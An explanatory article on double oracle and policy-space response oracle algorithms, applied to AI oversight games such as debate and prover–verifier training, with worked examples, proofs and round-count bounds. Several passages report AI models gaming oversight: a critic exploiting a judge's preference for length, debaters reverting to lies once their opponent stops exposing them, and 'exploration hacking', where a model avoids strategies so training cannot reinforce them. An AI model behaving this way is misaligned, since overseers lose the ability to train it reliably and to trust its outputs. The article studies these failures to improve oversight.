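# Double oracle and policy-space response oracles for games with huge strategy spaces, and what they offer oversight training

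## Equilibria, best responses and oversight games

The double oracle algorithm solves two-player games that have too many strategies to write down. It works on a short list of strategies for each player and adds to the lists as needed. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the idea to games in which the players are programs that learn by trial and error. According to *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), double oracle dates from 2003 and grew out of research on robust planning. PSRO dates from 2017, and algorithms inspired by it have reached the top level of play in Barrage Stratego and StarCraft.

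Several AI safety proposals for supervising language models that are more capable than their supervisors turn training into a game, with rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The game is very large, and working out whether a trained model plays that strategy requires some vocabulary from game theory.

### Zero-sum games and their value

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so one table of the first player's payoffs describes the whole game. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) begins with a betting game called Pick-a-Hand. Hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. Chooser names a hand and wins whatever is in it.

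| Payoff to Chooser | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser names left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser names right | 0 | 2 |

A pure strategy is a complete, deterministic rule for playing. In this game it is a choice of hand, and in chess it would be a reply to every position. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A best response to an opponent's strategy is one that earns the most against it. If Hider always uses the left hand, Chooser's best response is left. Hider's best response to that is right, and Chooser then does best by switching to right too. This sends Hider back to left, so no pair of pure strategies is stable.

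The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If Hider uses the left hand two-thirds of the time, Chooser wins 2/3 of a coin on average with either guess. If Chooser guesses left two-thirds of the time, the average is again 2/3 whatever Hider does. When both do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, a player can gain at most ε by changing alone.

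The figure 2/3 is the value of the game. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses mixed strategy x and the second uses y. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number v with

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = v = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left side, the first player announces a mixture and the opponent picks the most damaging reply; on the right side, the second player announces first. Announcing first is no disadvantage, provided the players may randomise. The result also depends on the game being finite. In an exercise from Karlin and Peres, two players each name a positive integer, and the player with the lower number pays the other a dollar. Every number loses to a larger one, there is no equilibrium, and neither player can guarantee anything better than losing the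 dollar.

An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game secures the game's value against every opponent, so a player who has one doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. Let (x\*, y\*) be an equilibrium in which the first player's payoff is v. Since y\* is a best response to x\*, no other y pushes that payoff lower, so x\* earns at least v against any opponent. By the same reasoning, y\* never concedes more than v. It follows that all equilibria have payoff v, and that combining x from one equilibrium with y from another also gives an equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out that games in general lack this second property.

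Outside zero-sum games the argument fails at its first step, because the opponent's best response is not necessarily the reply that hurts the player most. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. If one driver plays "left" from the first equilibrium and the other plays "right" from the second, both get 0, although either could have secured an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin. In this game, an equilibrium strategy protects its player only if the opponent plays the same equilibrium.

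Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

[max over x′ of u(x′, y) − u(x, y)] + [u(x, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)] = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′).

Suppose both players of Pick-a-Hand toss fair coins, for an expected payoff of 0.75. Chooser could raise it to 1 by always naming right, and Hider could cut it to 0.5 by always using the left hand. Exploitability is the sum of these two gains, in which the current payoff cancels, leaving 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It is zero exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses this sum, but *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) divides it by the number of players, which would give 0.25 here. Game theorists often take the largest single gain instead, because it corresponds directly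 to ε. Anyone comparing published figures has to convert them to the same measure first.

### Reinforcement learning as a search for good responses

Both maxima in the formula run over every strategy in the game. With two rows, one can read them off the table. A language model has far too many strategies to list, so developers use reinforcement learning instead. The model has a policy, meaning its way of producing text in every context. It writes a batch of answers, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives the objective in its usual form, which is to maximise the expected reward over samples that the model itself generates. An answer that the model would write once in 10^30 attempts will not appear among those samples,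 so the algorithm gets no information about it, however well it would have scored. When the reward curve flattens, the changes the algorithm is trying have stopped helping. This does not prove that the policy is optimal, as checking every row would for a strategy in a small table.

### Debate and prover–verifier games

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. Each agent maximises its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

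One of their examples shows how a weak judge might referee strong debaters. Alice states how many primes there are up to some very large number, and how many of them lie below the halfway point. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do addition and test that number.

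The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question and hope that, if the claim holds, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in all Nash equilibria. An honest equilibrium of debate is a pair of strategies in which the answering player gives true answers and could not win more often by giving false ones. The hope has to cover all equilibria because the value of a zero-sum game determines only how often each side wins. If some false answer convinces the judge just as well as the true one, a dishonest equilibrium with the same value can exist alongside the honest one.

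Current training runs use a simpler format. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. A weaker, frozen model votes eight times on whether the generator should win. The generator's reward is the fraction r of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. These rewards sum to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria. Penalties for overlong critiques and malformed output apply to only one player, so the game only approximately fits the theory. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, against 72.6% with the same judge but no critic, and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer with debate.

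In preliminary runs without a word limit, however, the critic's attacks grew long, and the critic won on almost all prompts because the judge favoured length. Better equilibrium-finding would not have helped, because the payoffs themselves rewarded length. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found that much depends on the judge. Without any training, a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

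The second kind of oversight game has different incentives. In the prover–verifier game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a trusted but weak verifier answers a yes-or-no question after reading a message from a stronger, untrusted prover. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover sends coordinates for the verifier to check. The verifier's rule is complete if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is yes, and sound if no prover can trick it into a yes when the right answer is no. In an honest equilibrium, the rule has both properties, and the prover sends real evidence when it exists and gains nothing by faking it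 when it doesn't.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) adapts this to language models that write out solutions. Its soundness condition requires that, for every problem, the verifier give a score of zero to every possible text that ends in a wrong answer.

When the right answer is yes, the prover and verifier want the same thing, so the game is not zero-sum and the difficulty from the two-drivers example returns. Anil and colleagues observe that a verifier who ignores the prover can be part of a Nash equilibrium, because the prover gains nothing by improving evidence that goes unread and the verifier gains nothing by reading uninformative messages. The protocol is then useless even though exploitability is zero. They solve this by having the verifier commit to a rule before anyone sees the problem and the prover respond optimally to that rule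 (a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader). They prove that, in their model, reaching such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol, since a verifier with a worse rule would do better by switching and letting the prover adapt. The result does not hold if the prover commits first.

### The number of strategies

Suppose a player's only move is to write a text of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each token multiplies the options by 50,000, so the player can choose from 50,000^1,000 texts, or about 10^4,699. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even a 150-word critique, the longest limit that Kenton and colleagues tried, is perhaps 200 tokens long and so has about 10^940 possibilities.

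A strategy is a complete rule, so a policy that reacts to prompts must fix a reply to every possible prompt. With 10^4,699 possible replies to each prompt, just 100 possible prompts allow around 10^469,900 deterministic policies. A critic must be ready for any of the 10^4,699 solutions the generator might write, so the number of its strategies is a power of ten whose exponent has about 4,700 digits. A network with a fixed number of parameters can express only a fraction of these strategies, but still far too many to list.

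### Existence, computation and what training has found

It is easy to show that an equilibrium exists, because there are only finitely many texts of bounded length over a finite vocabulary. The minimax theorem therefore applies to debate, and Nash's more general existence theorem applies to the simultaneous prover–verifier game. But the resulting equilibrium is a mixture over the whole enormous set, with no limit on the computation its strategies may require. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system, including a proof that some pair of models with realistic computing budgets is in approximate equilibrium. This equilibrium is between whole policies, so one lost debate does not show whether the models are in equilibrium.

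Shah notes in lecture slides on game theory that an algorithm can compute an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in table form in time polynomial in the number of actions. For general games, the problem is hard even with two players. Even polynomial time is too long when there are 10^4,699 actions. Self-play, in which a model trains against itself, needs no table, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that it converges stably to optimal play. They describe how both debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, after which one could go back to lying and win for a while. Best responses in Pick-a-Hand cycle in the same way, on a much smaller scale.

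Buhl and colleagues divide the claim that training has found an equilibrium into two parts. The first is that training has reached a local equilibrium, and diminishing returns from further training are evidence for it. The second is that the local equilibrium is also an approximate global one, in which neither player could gain much from any change of policy. They call the lack of robust evidence here a major gap. For instance, a model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them, which they call exploration hacking.

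The exploitability formula takes a maximum over all strategies. A developer who cannot compute that maximum has to use the best attack that a search has found, and Bighashdel and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A low figure may mean that the players are strong or that the search was weak. Kim and Lee's verifier has the same limitation. Their theorem covers every possible text, but in training they alternate between a model that learns to write persuasive proofs and a verifier that learns from a mixture of the proofs written so far, so the only false proofs it learns from are those that training happened to produce.

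A huge game can have a small solution. Karlin and Peres describe a game called Plus One, in which two players each write down a number from 1 to n. If the numbers differ by one, the player with the higher number wins a dollar from the other. If they differ by more, the player with the higher number pays the other two dollars. However large n is, the optimal strategy plays only 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so a three-by-three table is enough to solve the game even if n is 10^4,699. We can tell which numbers to ignore in Plus One from the pattern of the payoffs, but nobody can inspect the payoffs of a debate that way, so we have to start by guessing a small population of strategies for each player. We then solve the restricted game in which the players may use only those strategies, and enlarge the population whenever a search of the full game finds a strategy that does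 better against the solution.

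## The double oracle algorithm with exact best responses

### A robot and hidden sensors

This procedure comes from robotics. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) wanted to send a robot across a known map to a goal while an opponent watched for it with sensors that the robot could not detect. They were planning for games of laser tag in a hall at Carnegie Mellon University. In their example, the opponent has one sensor with 32 possible placements, from four positions and eight directions. The robot receives a small penalty for each move and a much larger one for each map cell where the sensor sees it. The opponent tries to maximize the total penalty.

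This is a zero-sum game in which the robot's pure strategies are routes and the opponent's are sensor placements. Both sides should randomise, because the opponent can cover a predictable route and the robot can avoid a predictable sensor. In the solution, the robot mixes several routes to three possible goals, and the opponent chooses one of four placements, out of 32, 99% of the time.

There are far too many routes to list in a table. But if the robot knew the probability of each placement, it could calculate an expected cost for every cell and use an ordinary shortest-path algorithm to find the route with the lowest total. A procedure like this, which finds a best response to any given mixed strategy, is called a best-response oracle. The oracle can always return a pure strategy, because a mixture's payoff is only the average of its components' payoffs.

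The oracle is fast here because the robot learns nothing about the sensors on the way. If it could tell when a sensor was watching, its best plan would depend on what it had noticed so far, and McMahan and colleagues point out that such planning problems are hard to solve.

### One oracle

McMahan and colleagues adapted a method from Benders's *Partitioning procedures for solving mixed-variables programming problems* (1962) to compute an equilibrium from best responses. According to Aardal, Hurkens and Lenstra, Benders designed it for optimisation problems with two groups of variables, one of which makes the problem harder. The method alternates between two smaller problems. Solving the master problem gives values for the difficult variables, solving the subproblem gives the best values for the others, and the result is added to the master problem as a new constraint.

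In the robot's case, the master problem is to choose the sensor mixture, and the subproblem is to find the lowest-cost route. The resulting single-oracle algorithm keeps a list of routes. In each round, a linear program finds the sensor mixture that maximizes the robot's cost when it can use only the listed routes. The oracle then searches all routes for the one with the lowest cost against that mixture, and the algorithm adds it to the list.

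Each round also gives two bounds on the value of the game, which is the robot's expected cost when both sides play optimally. The linear program's answer is an upper bound, because having more routes to choose from can't raise the robot's cost. The cost of the oracle's route is a lower bound, because no route has a lower cost against this mixture and the opponent might have a more damaging mixture. If the oracle returns a route that is already on the list, the bounds are equal and the algorithm stops.

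The single-oracle algorithm still has to keep every sensor placement in memory. With two sensors and 100 possible positions there are 4,950 placements, and each needs its own table of costs for every cell and direction of movement. On the finest map that McMahan and colleagues used, 32 of these tables took up about 236 megabytes. At that rate, all 4,950 tables would need about 36 gigabytes, but their computer had half a gigabyte.

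### Two oracles

The double oracle algorithm keeps a short list of strategies for each player. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) cites earlier work on solving a large game through small restricted ones, by Wilson in 1972 and by Koller and Megiddo in 1996. In 2003, McMahan and colleagues introduced the use of a best-response oracle for each player to select the strategies that go into the restricted game.

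As before, let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff, which the first player wants to raise and the second to lower. The algorithm starts with at least one arbitrary strategy in each population and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the restricted game by linear programming. This gives a mixed strategy x over the first player's population and a mixed strategy y over the second player's.
2. Ask the first player's oracle for a best response to y among all strategies in the full game. Call its payoff U.
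3. Ask the second player's oracle for a best response to x, again in the full game. Call the first player's payoff against it L.
4. If U − L is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop and return x and y. Otherwise, add both responses to the populations and go back to step 1.

The linear program in step 1 is small. Its unknowns are the probabilities in x and a guaranteed payoff w. It maximizes w, with one constraint for each strategy in the opponent's population, which is that x must earn at least w against that strategy. The solver also gets y from this calculation, through the dual problem.

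U is an upper bound on the value of the full game, because the second player can limit the first player's payoff to at most U by playing y. L is a lower bound, because x earns the first player at least L against every strategy. The difference U − L is the exploitability of the pair (x, y), so the two oracles compute it in every round.

The gap doesn't necessarily shrink from one round to the next, even in finite games (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020, *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*). McMahan (2006), in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, therefore records the highest L and the lowest U so far, along with the strategies that achieved them. The two strategies may come from different rounds, but they still form a valid pair because each guarantees its own bound against every opponent.

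### A worked example

In a small example of an oversight game, an answerer can be honest or tell one of three lies, A, B or D. A checker has time to look for only one lie, using check a, b or d. The answerer gets 0 for honesty, 1 for a lie that escapes the check, and −3 for a caught lie. The checker's payoff is the negative of the answerer's.

| Payoff to the answerer | Check a | Check b | Check d |
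|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie A | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie B | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Lie D | 1 | 1 | −3 |

If the checker looks for a particular lie with probability q, that lie has an expected payoff of 1 − 4q. So if the checker uses each check at least a quarter of the time, no lie has a positive expected payoff. The value of the game is 0, and the answerer's only equilibrium strategy is honesty.

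Suppose the answerer's only starting strategy is honesty and the checker's only starting check is a. If a strategy already in the population ties for best response, the oracle returns that one.

| Round | Answerer's population | Checker's population | Restricted equilibrium | L | U | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | a | honest against a | 0 | 1 | lie B |
| 2 | honest, B | a | B against a | −3 | 1 | check b |
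| 3 | honest, B | a, b | honest against a and b, half each | 0 | 1 | lie D |
| 4 | honest, B, D | a, b | D against a and b, half each | −3 | 1 | check d |
| 5 | honest, B, D | a, b, d | honest against a, b and d, a third each | 0 | 0 | nothing |

In round 1, lies B and D both have a payoff of 1 against check a, and we break the tie in favour of B. In round 2, the answerer tells lie B because the checker isn't checking for it, and the checker's oracle responds with b. The gap between the bounds grows from 1 to 4 in this round, although the run is making progress.

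In round 3, the restricted game's solution has the same payoff as the full game, 0, and the correct strategy for the answerer, which is honesty. The answerer doesn't play B because it would yield −1 against the half-and-half mixture. Only the checker's strategy is wrong, and this can't be detected within the restricted game. The answerer's oracle searches the full game and finds that D, which neither check catches, yields 1. If a search missed D here, the run would stop with a checker that D can beat.

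D enters the restricted game. In round 4 the answerer always plays D, and the checker's oracle responds with d. In round 5 the checker plays each of three checks with probability 1/3, so every lie has an expected payoff of 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. The answerer's best response is honesty, and both bounds are 0, so the algorithm stops.

Lie A never entered the answerer's population, but leaving it out was safe because in the last round the oracle compared it with every other strategy and computed a payoff of −1/3 for it. The checker's mixture deters A because it includes check a, which was in the population only because we started with it.

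We made several choices besides breaking the tie between B and D. Every check does equally well against an honest answerer, so in rounds 1 and 3 the checker's oracle could have returned a new check instead of an old one. In equilibrium, the checker could have used b with any probability of at least 1/4 in round 3, and any mixture of a and b in round 4. In round 5, b and d each need a probability of at least 1/4, but a has no minimum because A isn't in the restricted game.

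That last choice affects which strategies enter the population. Linear programming solvers that use the simplex method return a corner of the set of solutions, and the equal mixture is not a corner. One of the three corners plays a with probability 1/2 and b and d with probability 1/4 each, and the algorithm stops there too. The other two never play a. Lie A then has a payoff of 1, so it enters the population after all, and the algorithm needs a sixth round. The final value is 0 and the answerer ends up honest in every case, but how ties are broken can affect both the final populations and the number of rounds. Some of the results in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) hold only if ties are broken in the worst possible way.

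*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes a common alternative stopping rule, which is to stop when the value of the restricted game barely changes from one round to the next. This rule can stop too early. Suppose that in round 1 the checker's oracle had broken its tie in favour of b. Lie B and check b would have entered together, and the second restricted game would have had value 0, like the first. The alternative rule would have stopped there, even though D would still earn 1 against an equal mixture of a and b.

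### Why the algorithm finds an equilibrium

McMahan and colleagues prove in three steps that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium of the full game. Let v be the value of the full game and w = u(x, y) the payoff in the current restricted equilibrium.

The first step is to show that v lies between L and U. If the second player plays y, the first player can earn at most U, the payoff of the best response to y, so v ≤ U. If the first player plays x, it earns at least L, so v ≥ L. This step needs exact best responses because a suboptimal response to y might earn less than v, and its payoff would then not be an upper bound.

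Next, a small gap implies an approximate equilibrium. The first player can gain U − w by switching to a best response, and the second player can gain w − L. Neither gain is negative, because each player can keep their current strategy. The gains sum to U − L, so if U − L ≤ ε, neither player can gain more than ε and the pair is an ε-equilibrium. If the gap is zero, the equilibrium is exact. This step also uses exact best responses, since otherwise U − w and w − L would not be the most that the players could gain.

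Whenever the gap is positive, at least one oracle returns a new strategy. To see why, suppose both return strategies already in the populations. The first player's response r was available in the restricted game, where x is optimal against y, so r earns no more than x, and U = u(r, y) ≤ w. The same argument for the second player gives L ≥ w. Hence U ≤ L, and since U is never less than L, the gap is zero. The players have finitely many pure strategies, so the algorithm must eventually stop. At worst it adds every strategy, and the restricted game becomes the full game.

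The third step uses exact best responses again, because a weak search could return an old strategy when a better new one exists. It also requires an exact solution of the restricted game, since it assumes that x is optimal within its population. The first two steps don't need an exact solution, because they hold for any pair of strategies, however the algorithm found them. An inaccurate linear programming solver might therefore stall the algorithm, but it couldn't make a bad pair pass the test. The convergence theorem in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) explicitly assumes that every oracle query returns an exact best response.

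All three steps also assume exact payoffs, but small errors in the payoffs cause only small errors in the results. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if no payoff is off by more than δ, then U and L are each off by at most δ, and the gap by at most 2δ. For example, if every payoff is accurate to within 0.01 and the algorithm stops at a gap of 0.03, the true gap is at most 0.05. The error from a search that misses a strategy has no similar limit, because the missed strategy could be worth any amount.

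Only the last step relies on the game being finite. Adam and colleagues extend the result to games with continuous payoffs whose strategies are points in a closed and bounded region. The algorithm still stops after finitely many rounds if the tolerance is positive. If the tolerance is zero, it may run forever, but some subsequence of its strategy pairs converges to an equilibrium.

The proof holds for any starting populations, so guessing them is safe. Wang and colleagues tested this on inspection games in which a defender inspects three of 40 targets and an attacker attacks three, giving each player 9,880 pure strategies. They trained a model on games they had already solved and had it propose 50 starting strategies per player for each new game. An exact oracle then searched all 9,880 strategies for best responses. With up to ten rounds of additions, all 150 test runs met the tolerance,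 after an average of 4.4 oracle calls. In a smaller version with 30 targets and three rounds of additions, 88% of runs met the tolerance from the proposed starting point, compared with 0.7% from an ordinary one.

They also tried skipping one of the two oracle checks. On games with 16 targets, using their simpler proposal model, they accepted a solution once the attacker had no good deviation, even if the defender had one. This test wrongly accepted solutions at a rate of 36%. We would make the same mistake in round 3 of the worked example if we asked only whether the checker could do better. The checker can't do better against an honest answerer, so we would accept a checker who never looks for D.

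### Running times

McMahan and colleagues compared double oracle with solving the game directly by linear programming. The linear program used a compact formulation with one constraint for each combination of cell and direction of movement, rather than listing every route. This required as many as 244,000 constraints on a grid of 135 by 113 cells. They ran both methods on a 1 GHz Pentium III and averaged the results over five runs.

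| Problem | Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

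On problem E, double oracle was about 476 times as fast as the direct solver. That figure overstates the advantage, because the direct solver was running short of memory on problems C, D and E, and the double oracle times leave out the overhead of calling the linear programming software. On the two smallest problems, the speed-up was between 12 and 30 times. McMahan gives the tolerance as 0.005, while a move costs about 1 and being seen costs at least 10, so the solutions were exact for practical purposes.

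The number of rounds stayed low as the maps grew. Problem G has 25 times as many cells as problem A, and both took 15 rounds. Problem B has the most placements, 328, and took the most rounds, 47, so the algorithm added at most 47 of those placements. If the algorithm had needed every route and placement, it would have been slower than solving the game directly. McMahan and colleagues expected to avoid this because many strategies, such as routes that wander far out of the way, are never worth using. The proof guarantees only that the number of rounds won't exceed the number of strategies, and Zhang and Sandholm construct games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game's description.

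Double oracle also beat the single-oracle version on all seven problems, by the widest margin where there were many placements. Its oracle for the opponent was crude, trying every placement in turn, but this took almost no time. Finding routes took at least 90% of the total time.

### When exact best responses are hard to compute

An exact oracle doesn't have to be fast. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, used double oracle to place police checkpoints on the roads of Mumbai, where an attacker picks a route from the coast to a target. Even a fully connected network of 20 junctions allows about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints and 6.6 × 10^18 routes. They proved that finding a best response is NP-hard for both players, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They still computed exact best responses,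 using integer programming, and could handle a simplified map of southern Mumbai with about 250 junctions and 600 streets.

Two years later, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013), in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, extended this to the whole city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. One of their improvements was to call the exact oracles less often. In each round, a quick heuristic first looks for a strategy that improves on the current solution by more than a small margin. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it, since a strategy doesn't have to be the best available to be worth adding. If it doesn't, the algorithm calls the exact oracle, because the heuristic may have missed an improvement. The algorithm stops only after an exact search for each player has found no improvement larger than the tolerance.

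## How many rounds the algorithm can need

Double oracle saves work only if it stops after far fewer rounds than there are strategies. The convergence proof gives only a loose limit. *CAP-DO* notes that there can't be more additions than strategies missing from the starting populations. In the paper's larger inspection games, the limit is 19,660 additions, but the runs needed fewer than five oracle calls on average. With 10^4,699 strategies the limit is no help, and the number of rounds depends on the structure of the game.

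### Near-equilibria with few strategies

There is some reason for optimism. In 1994 Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that each player of a zero-sum game has a nearly optimal mixed strategy that uses few pure strategies. Althöfer proved the same thing independently. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has N pure strategies, a player can come within ε of the game's value by choosing uniformly from a list of

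k = ln N / (2ε²)

strategies, rounded up, where the list may contain repeats.

To prove this, suppose we draw k pure strategies at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any one opposing strategy, the chance that their average payoff falls short of the game's value by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). If k is larger than ln N / (2ε²), this chance is below 1/N. Across all N opposing strategies, the expected number that cause such a shortfall is then below one, so for at least one list of k strategies the number is zero.

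For N = 10^4,699 and ε = 0.1, ln N is about 10,820 and the list has about 541,000 entries. The list grows with the logarithm of N, so doubling the length of the texts doubles the list, and halving ε quadruples it. The theorem puts each player within ε of the value, so exploitability, the sum of both players' gains, could be as high as 2ε. Getting exploitability down to 0.1 would take about 2.2 million strategies per player.

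N counts the opponent's strategies, so the bound can differ greatly between the players when one replies to the other. A critic who faces 10^4,699 possible solutions needs at most 541,000 rules for writing critiques. For the generator, N is the number of possible rules of this kind. If critiques can also be 1,000 tokens long, the logarithm of N is around 10^4,703, so the bound exceeds the number of texts the generator could write. Counting only the rules that a particular network can express gives a smaller bound. A critic with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^11) policies, which lowers the bound on the generator's list to about 5.5 trillion entries.

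Exact equilibria can use many more strategies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that there are arbitrarily large games in which every exact equilibrium uses every strategy. It also gives a version of the small-support theorem for two-player games that are not zero-sum, and this version would cover prover–verifier games.

The proof starts by sampling from an optimal strategy, which is what the algorithm is meant to find. Other methods can find a short list without one, but they need the whole payoff table. algnotes' *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* describes one that adds a single best response per step. For a game with value 0.5 and the same N and error as before, it would take about 1.1 million steps. Each best response is to a mixture over all the opponent's pure strategies, weighted by how well each would have done so far, so the method has to update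 10^4,699 running totals at each step. Double oracle avoids this by responding only to mixtures over its population, but it loses the guarantee that the number of steps grows with ln N.

The game Plus One, whose equilibrium uses only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, shows how much this can matter. If both players start with 1, double oracle adds 2, then 3, and stops in the third round, however many numbers there are. But suppose there are 100 numbers and both players start with 100. Every number up to 98 is an equally good response, because a number lower by two or more wins two dollars. If the oracle breaks ties by returning 98, then 96, then 94, and so on, the run takes 52 rounds to find the same three-number solution.

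### Two games that take exponentially many rounds

Better tie-breaking would fix the problem in Plus One, but Zhang and Sandholm show that it doesn't help in general. Their games can be described compactly by a machine that reads both players' moves and has a number of states proportional to k, but each player has 2^k strategies.

In the first game, a hider chooses a string of k bits and a guesser tries to guess it. The guesser wins 1 from the hider if the strings match and loses 1 otherwise. In an exact equilibrium, both players must choose uniformly from all 2^k strings. If the guesser never named some string, the hider would always choose it. Double oracle therefore has to find every string before it can stop with a gap of zero, regardless of the starting populations or how it breaks ties.

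An approximate equilibrium needs far fewer rounds. Suppose both populations contain the same t strings. In the restricted equilibrium, both players choose uniformly among them, and the hider's expected payoff is 1 − 2/t. A new string would raise this to 1, so exploitability is 2/t. The hider's oracle adds a new string, the guesser's oracle adds the same string one round later, and exploitability falls to 2/(t + 1). Reaching 0.01 requires 200 strings, which takes about 400 rounds whether the full game has a thousand strings or 10^4,699. Zhang and Sandholm give the general rate as O(1/ε) rounds for exploitability ε.

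This rate assumes that the oracle breaks ties in favor of old strings, as in the worked example with the answerer and checker. In the round when the guesser is catching up, the hider already has a string that never gets caught, and any unused string would do equally well. If the oracle returned an unused string each time, the guesser would always be one string behind, and exploitability would stay at 2 until the strings ran out.

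Zhang and Sandholm's second game does not rely on ties between best responses. Two players each choose a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one, and equal numbers score 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1, so it uses one strategy per player. The table shows a run with n = 4 in which both players start with 0.

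| Round | Numbers in each population | Both players choose | Best response | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 all beat 0, but playing 1 has a payoff of 2, while playing 2 or 3 has a payoff of only 1. The best response is always one step above the opponent's number, so the players go through every number in turn. The gap is 4 in each of the first three rounds and then drops to 0, so it gives no sign of progress along the way.

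With n = 2^k, a machine with O(k) states can still run the game. It reads the binary digits of both numbers from the left and tracks whether the difference is zero, could still be one, or is certainly larger. If the two starting numbers are random, there is a fair chance that both are in the lower half, and the algorithm then needs at least 2^(k−1) rounds, or about 550 billion for 40-bit numbers. Zhang and Sandholm prove that the expected number of rounds is proportional to 2^k, even with a constant tolerance. The restricted equilibrium and the best responses are unique in every round, so no rule for breaking ties can shorten the run.

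The paper constructs five families of games, and some of the results depend on how ties are broken. In the table, "worst case" means that ties are broken in whatever way makes the run longest.

| Game | Type | Starting strategies | Tie-breaking | Tolerance for which the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | zero-sum, players see the state | any | any | exponentially small |
| Bigger number | zero-sum, players don't see the state | random | no ties arise | constant |
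| Weak bigger number | zero-sum, players see the state | random | worst case for best responses | below 2 |
| Incrementing game | not zero-sum, game tree | worst case | worst case for restricted equilibria | below 1/k |
| Matching pennies in one of k states | zero-sum, game tree, players see the state | worst case | worst case for both | below 2/k |

In the weak bigger-number game, the player with the higher number always wins 1, with no bonus for winning by one, so every higher number is an equally good response. An oracle that chose among them at random would skip about half of the remaining numbers each time, so the number of rounds would grow in proportion to k instead of 2^k.

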